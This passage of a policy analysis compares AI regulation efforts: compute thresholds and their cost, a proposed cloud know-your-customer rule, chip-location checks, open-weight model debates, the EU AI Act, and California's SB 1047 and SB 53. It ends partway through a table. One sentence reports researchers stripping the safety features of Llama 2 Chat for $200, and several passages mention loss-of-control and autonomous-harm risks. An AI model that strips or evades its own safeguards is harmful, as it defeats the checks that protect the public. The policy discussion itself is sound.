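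A threshold in operations is easier to picture as a dollar cost. If a chip performs *r* useful operations per second and rents for *p* dollars an hour, a training run of *N* operations costs *N* × *p* / (3,600 × *r*) dollars. The table uses *r* = 4 × 10¹⁴ and *p* = 2.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Cost if computing becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General threshold in the 2023 order | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million | $13.9 million |
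| GPT-4 (estimated) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | $28 million | $2.8 million |
| Threshold for biological models | 10²³ | 69,000 | $139,000 | $13,900 |

A developer would have to run 10,000 chips continuously for over nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, which few companies can afford. A hundred chips could perform 10²³ operations in about a month, at a price many university laboratories and start-ups could afford. A rule that applied the lower threshold to every kind of model could therefore cover thousands of customers. The 2023 order avoided this by applying the lower threshold only to biological models.

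Sastry and colleagues say that renting the computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. This is correct as a minimum, but the chip speed and price in their footnote imply about $524 million. At the same rates, $100 million is roughly what GPT-4's training run would cost. At either price, the threshold was far beyond an ordinary cloud customer in 2024.

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations gradually covers more people as computing gets cheaper and more customers can afford that much. Better algorithms also let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Raising it would spare smaller customers but miss more of those models. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review thresholds at least once a year. That seems sensible, but it would repeatedly give officials discretion over who has to report,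 and civil-liberties groups usually want to limit such discretion.

Some dangerous models may never reach a high threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A threshold low enough to catch every specialised model of that size would also cover much harmless research.

### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), it would have required American cloud companies to set up a programme for identifying foreign customers and to report transactions in which a foreigner might train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks.

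The proposal combined two presidential orders with different purposes. In January 2021, President Trump had ordered identity checks to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers. Biden's 2023 order added the reports on AI training. As a result, the identity checks had no computing threshold. A foreign student who rented one chip for an hour, which cost $2 in the example above, would have had to go through them.

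CDT (2024) set out the consequences in its official comment. For each foreign customer, a cloud company would have to record:

- name, postal address, email address and telephone number
- account number, and the credit card or cryptocurrency wallet used for payment
- the IP address, date and time of every visit to the account

The company would have to keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The rule would affect Americans too, because the company would have to ask anyone who claimed to be American for supporting information. A driving licence would not be enough, since foreigners can get one. CDT expected companies to ask for passports or green cards and keep copies in case of an audit. It worried particularly about journalists and dissidents, and pointed out that the stored copies would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop.

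CDT argued that the proposed rule would make companies break the Stored Communications Act by requiring reports on AI training to the Commerce Department. That federal privacy law generally stops cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. CDT also thought the definition of a reportable model was far too broad. The definition could fit almost any text generator, because it covered any model that "could be used" for activities including disinformation and social engineering, subject to technical conditions that the department had not yet written.

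The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that cloud companies would also have to decide whether a customer might be training such a model. To do this, they would probably have to monitor what customers do. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, lawyers at another firm, noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the rule would extend to proxy services and to the systems that look up website addresses, which have little to do with training AI.

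CDT supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers, but it asked the department to drop the reports on AI training or limit them to companies outside the Stored Communications Act. It also asked the department to have identity documents destroyed promptly and to keep less information about foreigners for less time. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) also expressed concern about the collection and disclosure of user data under the rule. EFF, EPIC and the ACLU do not seem to have publicised comments of their own on the proposal. We can infer little about their views from this, since each has limited staff and many other rules to respond to.

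Catastrophic-risk researchers mainly reply that the rule can be much narrower. Sastry and colleagues argue that identity checks on direct buyers of very large amounts of computing power would barely affect consumers' privacy. A cloud company could find those buyers from information it already has, such as how many chips a customer rents and how the customer connects them. Sastry and colleagues were defending the AI part of Biden's order, but the Commerce Department had published its much wider proposal two weeks before their paper appeared.

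A 10²⁶ threshold would resolve most of CDT's worries about journalists, small customers and stored passports. It would not solve the legal problem, because the Stored Communications Act also protects large customers' records. Congress would have to create an exception, or the department would have to obtain a subpoena. Either seems possible with only a handful of customers involved.

The department had not completed the rule when Biden left office, and it is unclear whether it still intends to. In November 2026 it used export controls to deal with foreign customers instead. Its export-control bureau said the new rule would stop companies from avoiding limits on chip exports by renting the same chips remotely in a third country (BIS, 2026).

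The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes this as much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

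A data centre can hardly comply with this rule without finding out who owns its larger customers, although it isn't formally a know-your-customer rule. Those customers are companies, and small renters should not count as "significant", so the rule is closer to the narrow version that Sastry and colleagues defended. How close depends on how officials interpret "significant".

### Checking where exported chips are

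Location checks need less information about people. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not been smuggled to places such as China. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted several methods of verifying where chips are. Inspectors could visit the data centre and count the chips, or an American company that controlled the chips could certify that none were missing. The third option was a "ping" from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, to which the chip returns a reply that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area. A slow reply proves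 much less, because a busy network also causes delays.

The ping collects a chip's identity and rough location, but it does not need to reveal who is renting the chip or what it is computing. Who sees the result depends on the design. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that an independent body certified by the export-control bureau run the servers. It also recommends that one organisation keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. That would make smuggling easier to notice, but it would also create a central register of who holds advanced chips abroad.

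The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) supports the bill and tells its followers that ping-based checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". For individuals this is probably right, as long as the chip's software only answers the ping. The bill does not require the remote off switch that Sastry and colleagues warned about, but once a chip has to answer a distant server, a government could try to add one.

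In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said staff at Nvidia, an association member, had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CSET also concludes that pings are feasible, at a "non-trivial cost". It expects them to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks people have paid too little attention to their shortcomings.

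The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. WTFVote's *Chip Security Act* records a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a suitable mechanism and lets the department choose the method. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so the people being inspected could move incriminating items before the auditors arrive.

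In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bill would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence policy bill, which often includes other measures. Lawmakers were still negotiating in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

Regulators may eventually be able to check what a chip is doing while learning almost nothing else. Sastry and colleagues describe hardware that would show a regulator only whether a computation had followed the rules, perhaps with a single yes-or-no bit. They caution that this depends on the technology being feasible and secure. If it works, it would largely answer the privacy objection. The objection about concentrated power would remain, because somebody would still decide which computations break the rules.

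### Open-weight models and licensing

Rules on training become much less effective when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and change it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200. No reasonable computing threshold would be low enough to cover that. Someone who fears misuse therefore has a reason to want control before release, through a licence or an export restriction.

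In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public whether open-weight models needed special rules. It received more than 300 comments (NTIA 2024). The answers from civil-liberties groups and their allies varied more than one might expect.

| Comment | Open weights | Computing thresholds | Government licences or export controls |
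|---|---|---|---|
| Joint letter from EFF, CDT, Mozilla and others | Major benefits; regulate only well-defined extra risks | Should not be the only measure of risk | Broad controls could be harmful, impractical and unconstitutional |
| ACLU, Leadership Conference and two others | Helpful for audits, but no automatic exemption from regulation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EPIC's summary of its comment | Takes neither side | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

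EFF, CDT, Mozilla, the Open Source Initiative and 19 other organisations sent the Commerce Secretary a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). FLI, CAIS and Encode did not sign it. The signatories wanted officials to ask how much more harm people could do with an open model than they already can with closed models or the internet. They cited research finding little evidence that the computing power used in training predicts a model's effect on society. They also warned that a licensing system could hurt small firms most.

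Their constitutional argument comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when the government used export controls to stop people from publishing software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because nobody reads billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code, though researchers study and build on them.

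Two days later CDT (2024) submitted a longer comment of its own. CDT argued that open models spread power, and that if a few companies control the leading models, they can decide what knowledge and expression people may get from them. New America's Open Technology Institute also saw open models as a counterweight to a few dominant companies, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

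CDT thought the evidence for catastrophic misuse was weak. It said that the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is a lack of laboratories and materials, and that attackers had made only "incremental" use of AI in hacking. It called fears of AI escaping human control speculative, but agreed that they should not be dismissed. The points about hacking and loss of control rested on the models of early 2024, and AI is far more capable now, so CDT would have to make that case again today. CDT did want the government to develop ways to detect when a future open model became dangerous, and it accepted that this might involve information from developers. Any compulsory disclosure would have to be narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. This position leaves some room for a reporting rule like the one in the 2023 order.

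The ACLU joined a different comment, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024). It was mainly about discrimination in housing, jobs and credit. The coalition favored openness because it helps outsiders examine a system for bias, but said an employer who uses an open model to screen applicants should face the same rules as anyone else. EPIC (2024) similarly said that openness makes a model easier for independent experts to assess, but makes it harder to decide who is liable when the model causes harm.

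The ACLU's coalition also complained that a handful of cloud companies control the computing power that most AI developers need and have no obligation to host a competitor's open models. Sastry and colleagues, however, count the small number of suppliers among the four properties that make regulation practical. If competition policy broke up the market, regulators would find computing power harder to track.

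NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) did not recommend immediate restrictions on open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed, which was close to what CDT had asked for. It did not specify who would judge that evidence, a question that arose again in 2026 when federal officials began intervening in the release of closed models as well.

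## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU) set out to regulate AI much more broadly than the United States did. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Two campaigns tried to shape it. Digital-rights groups, Europe's civil-liberties groups for technology, wanted to ban the most intrusive surveillance and limit how police and migration authorities use AI. Catastrophic-risk groups wanted the law to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on.

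The Commission's proposal regulated AI mainly by what people use it for. It would have banned a few uses and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as judging job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use.

### What each campaign asked for

In November 2021 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and the international group Access Now led the drafting of *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a statement signed by more than 110 organisations. The Commission had proposed to ban police from using live remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, for example by their faces) in public, but with broad exceptions. The signatories wanted to remove the exceptions and extend the ban to all users and to searches of recorded footage. They also wanted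 bans on emotion recognition, crime prediction by police, and profiling that restricts the right to seek asylum.

FLI signed, although the statement contained nothing about general-purpose models and little that bears on human extinction.

In October 2022, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and six other rights groups joined the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, in a *Call for better protections of people affected at the source*. They asked the European Parliament to make developers of general-purpose systems manage risks, document their work and test for accuracy before selling their systems. They argued that one such system can underlie several hundred products, so a fault in it reaches all of them. The companies that build those products usually can't see how the system works or change it.

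They listed only present harms: extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, bias against Muslims and leaks of personal data. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), FLI had argued instead that May that general-purpose systems would spread into new areas faster than the EU could pass laws. Each side could support the same duties for its own reasons, which is close to the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas recommended.

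FLI's critics disliked its reasoning and associations, but after the quarrel over its pause letter they still wanted much the same law on general-purpose AI (GPAI). Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had accused FLI of fearmongering. About two weeks later, on 13 April 2023, Gebru joined staff of the AI Now Institute and others in the institute's policy brief, *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. More than 50 people and organisations supported it. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation backed the brief while warning against "being distracted by hype", according to the foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*.

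By July 2023 the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had begun their final negotiations, and the two campaigns wrote separately. In *EU Trilogues* (2023), 150 organisations repeated the call for surveillance bans and asked negotiators to reject the blanket exemption for national security that the Council had added. They also asked for "a clear set of obligations" on developers of general-purpose systems. FLI and The Future Society did not sign.

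That month, Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out FLI's own priorities in *FLI Position Paper*. They asked for outside assessment of general-purpose systems, a new EU agency, and rules to stop developers from avoiding their duties by declaring high-risk uses off limits. They cited both discrimination and chemical, biological and cyber weapons. None of their five recommendations would have limited police or migration authorities.

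Brakel and Uuk also wanted know-your-customer checks. A developer would have to ask its business customers what they planned to do with a system, check regularly that they were doing it, and cut them off if necessary. They wanted these checks to be no more than "necessary and proportionate". The customers would be companies, so this is less intrusive than the American plan to identify every foreigner who rents a chip. But a developer may find it hard to check what a company does with a chatbot without looking at what the company's users type.

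In September, 118 organisations signed *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), which opposed changes that would let developers decide whether their own systems were high-risk. FLI and The Future Society again did not sign, though FLI had objected to a similar loophole for general-purpose systems. FLI's recommendations suggest that surveillance was not among its priorities by then, and they are better evidence of this than its missing signature.

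### The attempt to exempt foundation models

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding rules on foundation models (a term that overlaps heavily with "general-purpose models") from the Act. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) describes the approach they preferred, codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Members of the Parliament had already walked out of a meeting over the issue, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*.

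The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* made a case that rights groups could easily accept. It argued for regulating the model itself because biased training data produces discriminatory results whatever the makers of later products do. It also argued that companies can leave a voluntary code, as X had left the EU's code on disinformation, and complained that self-regulation "outsources democratic decisions to private power". Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) told the three governments to stop delaying the negotiations and also called for strict public accountability for AI that police, migration and security authorities use.

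The best evidence of mutual support is Avaaz's *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights*, a joint letter from about two weeks before the final talks. Its 12 signatories included FLI, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks business lobbying. They demanded that the Act keep compulsory fundamental-rights impact assessments, in which an organisation must work out how a high-risk system could harm people's rights before using it. They also demanded that voluntary codes not replace rules on general-purpose models. Each community thus backed something the other had campaigned for. The signatories did not ask for a ban on biometric surveillance, the rights groups' most contested demand.

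### What the December bargain gave each side

Negotiators announced a deal on 9 December 2023 that gave the catastrophic-risk groups the principle they wanted, but without several of the details. The rights groups gained new duties on many users of AI but lost much of what they had asked for on police and security.

| Demand | Who made it | What the Act provided |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on remote biometric identification in public | Rights groups; FLI in 2021 | Police may use it, subject to safeguards |
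| No blanket exemption for national security | Rights groups | The Act does not cover national security or purely military systems |
| No self-exemption from the high-risk rules | Rights groups | Developers may exempt some systems, but must document why |
| Rights impact assessments for all high-risk uses | Rights groups; FLI in November 2023 | Required of public bodies and some private ones |
| Binding duties on general-purpose models | Both | Yes, with extra duties for the most advanced models |
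| Outside assessment of general-purpose models | FLI | No general requirement |
| Know-your-customer checks | FLI | No |
| New EU agency | FLI | An AI Office inside the Commission |

All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order.

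The Commission's first draft of the AI Act let police use live biometric identification in some cases, and the Council then added an exemption for national security. Governments had a legal argument for that exemption, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Rights groups feared that officials would stretch the term "national security", as some had when they used the spyware Pegasus against journalists and opposition politicians. The Parliament wanted an outright ban on biometric surveillance, according to The Next Web (2023).

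IAPP reports that negotiators in December settled foundation models first, then held a second marathon session on police and national security. The Council's press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), says the deal allows police use of AI "subject to safeguards". Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* draws on internal documents and attributes much of the result to secret lobbying by France and other states. It reports that loopholes in the Act let authorities use facial recognition against people because of their suspected politics or religion.

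The order of the talks is consistent with the Parliament giving up its surveillance ban to save the rules on general-purpose models, but it doesn't show that anyone made that trade. Governments wanted the security exemptions anyway, and many had no objection to regulating foundation models.

### Which risks the code of practice covers

The Act said little about how to assess systemic risk and left the details to a code of practice. Developers can sign the code to show how they comply, or demonstrate compliance another way. The Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign, so the arrangement differs from the voluntary code both communities had opposed.

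Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Their third draft, in March 2025, listed the risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model had to assess, including loss of control. It put other risks in an appendix for "potential consideration", including risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

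*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) was a joint reply to the Commission. The rights groups CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law signed it, as did The Future Society and Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that also works on advanced AI. The signatories pointed out that the optional list would weaken other parts of the code too. Outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had chosen, and the developer could withhold information about the rest from companies that build on its model.

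The signatories answered three arguments for the draft. One was that the draft followed safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks did little about human rights or child abuse material, so copying them would not satisfy the Act. Another argument was that harm to rights comes mostly from finished products. The signatories agreed that products matter but said training and fine-tuning also create such risks.

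The third argument was legal and harder to answer. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and some people took this to exclude fundamental rights. The signatories pointed out that the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, and that the Parliament's negotiators and the Spanish presidency had also objected to the draft. Both readings have some basis in the text. Bias against job applicants fits the definition poorly because small models show it too. Mass surveillance fits much better because a more capable model can analyze far more intercepted messages, so it would be odd to leave that risk to a company's discretion.

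The final code, which the Commission published in July 2025, kept a short compulsory list of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they decide for themselves which ones qualify.

Bengio was one of the chairs, so catastrophic-risk researchers were on both sides of this dispute. FLI did not sign the letter. The Future Society and Pour Demain did, although they had less to gain from it than the rights groups because the draft already required developers to assess loss of control. They also took a small risk, since the signatories knew that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign, and a longer list of risks to assess might have discouraged some of them. This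 is stronger evidence of cooperation than most joint letters provide, though neither group seems to have given up anything of its own.

### AlgorithmWatch's objection to longtermism

AlgorithmWatch helped draft the 2021 statement that FLI signed, and in 2023 AlgorithmWatch backed the demands of Gebru and AI Now on general-purpose models. It has nevertheless published one of the fullest arguments against the reasoning it associates with the catastrophic-risk community. Müller and Spielkamp say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to longtermism and to treating superintelligence as inevitable.

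Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. They think the 1% is a guess that looks like a measurement, since nobody can observe how often such an event happens. They also say that dignity and other rights don't belong in a calculation where a large enough benefit elsewhere can cancel them. In their view, near-term and long-term perspectives will therefore remain "structurally at odds" for as long as one of them relies on this method.

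Like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, they think present harms could lead to catastrophe. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy, and the weakened society could then fail to cooperate against a threat to its survival. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster from misaligned AI, but harder to model, so longtermists pay it less attention.

The objection works well against anyone whose argument depends on counting future generations, but less well against people who fear that AI could kill those alive today. It also doesn't describe the European campaign well, because FLI and The Future Society asked for the same duties as AlgorithmWatch and justified them by citing bias and leaks of personal data. Müller and Spielkamp may still be right that the two philosophies can't be reconciled, but their own organisation's record suggests that a coalition can work for a while without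 reconciling them.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a "digital omnibus", a law that changes several others at once. The Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July.

The amendments mostly delayed existing rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, calculates a 16-month delay, to December 2027, for the rules on high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The rules for AI inside regulated products were delayed by a year, to August 2028. The omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements, leaving it mainly to separate product-safety law.

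One official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI when the timeline was updated in October 2026. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, was also dissatisfied. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly bought itself time.

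The omnibus added bans on "nudifier" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and on the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The signatories of the 2025 letter had complained that the code made assessing these harms optional for model developers.

The delays mostly affected the provisions that rights groups had sought. The high-risk rules, including the impact assessments that FLI and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe had defended together, now won't apply to employers or welfare offices until the end of 2027. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

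It is unclear whether the two communities defended the Act together this time. A joint campaign would have been a good test of the alliance, because FLI had much less of its own programme at stake than in 2023. In April 2026, while the omnibus was going through, FLI was working on how the Commission would evaluate general-purpose models and punish violations. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) welcomed the Commission's draft rules on both. This was ordinary work for FLI and doesn't mean it accepted the delays elsewhere.

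## State laws on frontier developers, 2024 to 2026

While European officials were finishing the AI Act, California tried to regulate frontier developers itself. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September, but California passed a narrower law in 2025, and New York and Illinois then passed similar ones. California's legislative staff publish organisations' positions on each bill, so readers can see who changed sides between the two California bills.

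### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The text changed repeatedly. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June, a developer had to write a safety plan before training such a model and assess the model's risks before releasing it. If there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a "critical harm", the developer could not release it. Critical harms included:

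- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime for a person

Developers also had to be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors and could change the computing threshold from 2027. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

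Cloud companies also had to record the identity, means of payment, business purpose and IP addresses of any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to keep the records for seven years and give them to the state on request. This know-your-customer rule was much narrower than the one the Commerce Department had proposed that January.

The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. CalCompute mattered most to one of the bill's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against corporate concentration. The group told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and it wanted them to publish their prices and charge everyone fairly. When the bill passed, the group's director,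 Teri Olle, complained of Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power", according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

The other sponsors were Encode and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm. Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible. The sponsors thus had the kind of incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, with concern about market power as one reason for the bill and concern about catastrophe as another.

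### Where civil-liberties, labour and consumer groups stood

The June analysis listed 39 supporters, most of them AI safety organisations, start-ups or investors. The largest organisation outside those groups was the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose reasons the committee did not print. The Latino Community Foundation, which funds Latino-led organisations, was the closest to a civil-rights group. An ironworkers' union and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were on the Senate committee's list in April but not on the June list. Both may still have supported the bill, because the lists depend on which organisations have written to each committee.

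All 21 organisations that opposed the bill, or opposed it unless amended, represented businesses. One of them, the Civil Justice Association of California, has a name like a rights group's but campaigns to limit lawsuits. No civil-liberties, labour or consumer organisation was among the opponents in June. The ACLU, EPIC and CDT had no listed position.

That left two civil-liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the local group Oakland Privacy, which the committee recorded as "support if amended". The label was misleading for EFF, which said in its March 2024 letter that it could not support the bill as written and asked Wiener to make it a bill about CalCompute (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2024). That change would have removed nearly everything the catastrophic-risk sponsors wanted.

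EFF repeated the main complaint of 2023, that a focus on catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". It also objected that the March text counted "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model as a safety incident without defining "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". Under the same text, developers who wrongly judged a model safe could face criminal penalties, which EFF thought too harsh for a failure to predict the future.

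EFF borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to show why such predictions are difficult. A phishing email looks like any other email, and the malicious part is usually the web page it links to, which the model never sees. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails at all. This is a good argument against holding developers responsible for every misuse, but it is less persuasive for the harms in SB 1047, because a request for help growing a dangerous virus gives a model much more evidence of possible misuse than a request for an email about an urgent deadline.

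The know-your-customer rule worried EFF because the bill did not make clear how the state could demand the records or the shutdown of a model. EFF said this "opens the door to troublesome government control". The rule covered only customers who could train an enormous model, most of whom would be large companies with little claim to personal privacy, but that threshold did not limit what officials could do. A requirement to get a court's approval would have helped, and the catastrophic-risk side would have given up little by accepting it, since Sastry and colleagues had already recommended judicial review for rules of this kind.

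EFF and FLI did agree that private funding for CalCompute was risky. EFF wanted the state to pay for CalCompute in full, so that it would not become "beholden to the companies that it is trying to compete with". FLI told the Senate committee that private donations would probably come from the companies the bill regulated and could lead to regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its regulator. FLI asked Wiener to limit donors' influence and use public money where possible. A shared fear of concentrated power led the civil-liberties group and the catastrophic-risk group to propose almost the same amendment, apparently without coordinating. The June version of the bill still allowed private donations.

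Open-weight models were more contentious. Under the bill, a developer that published a model's weights would remain responsible for modified copies unless someone else had retrained the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of so many altered versions. It estimated that further training on about 200,000 tokens, the fragments of words a model processes, could begin to change a model's behaviour, while GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion. In August Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill still needed considerable work to avoid harming open-source developers. Mozilla had joined EFF and CDT in making similar arguments to the federal government that spring.

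Consumer advocates viewed the bill more favorably. Consumer Watchdog compared it to a rule that, 20 years earlier, might have made Facebook show that its products were safe.

### Amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill again in August. According to Fortune (2024), the changes replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one. They also removed the Frontier Model Division, but CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows that the final text kept a Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model. Fortune's report that the proposed regulator was removed is therefore only partly right. The final text also kept the know-your-customer rule, and annual audits would have begun in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version.

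The amendments reduced CalCompute to a consortium that would design a cluster if the legislature provided money. Eight business and free-market groups cited this as a reason for a veto in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, which called what remained "a mere feasibility study". The amendments gave EFF part of what it wanted on penalties but weakened the one programme it had asked Wiener to build the bill around.

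SB 1047 passed both chambers by wide margins. The Senate passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1047* (2024). Wiener's office gave the last vote as 29 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but rejected "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, as quoted in a later California Legislature analysis. He also objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings, for important decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

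The last objection resembles what many present-harms advocates had been saying, that the law should depend on how people use AI. They probably did not persuade Newsom, since the organised opposition came from business. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says he "buckled under industry pressure".

### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Its June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, reports of serious incidents and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

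The main change was that California would no longer decide whether a model was safe enough to release. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it deals with catastrophic risk, and the state can fine the developer for not following it. A developer could in principle comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, and the law relies on journalists, researchers and competitors to notice when a framework is weak.

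| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
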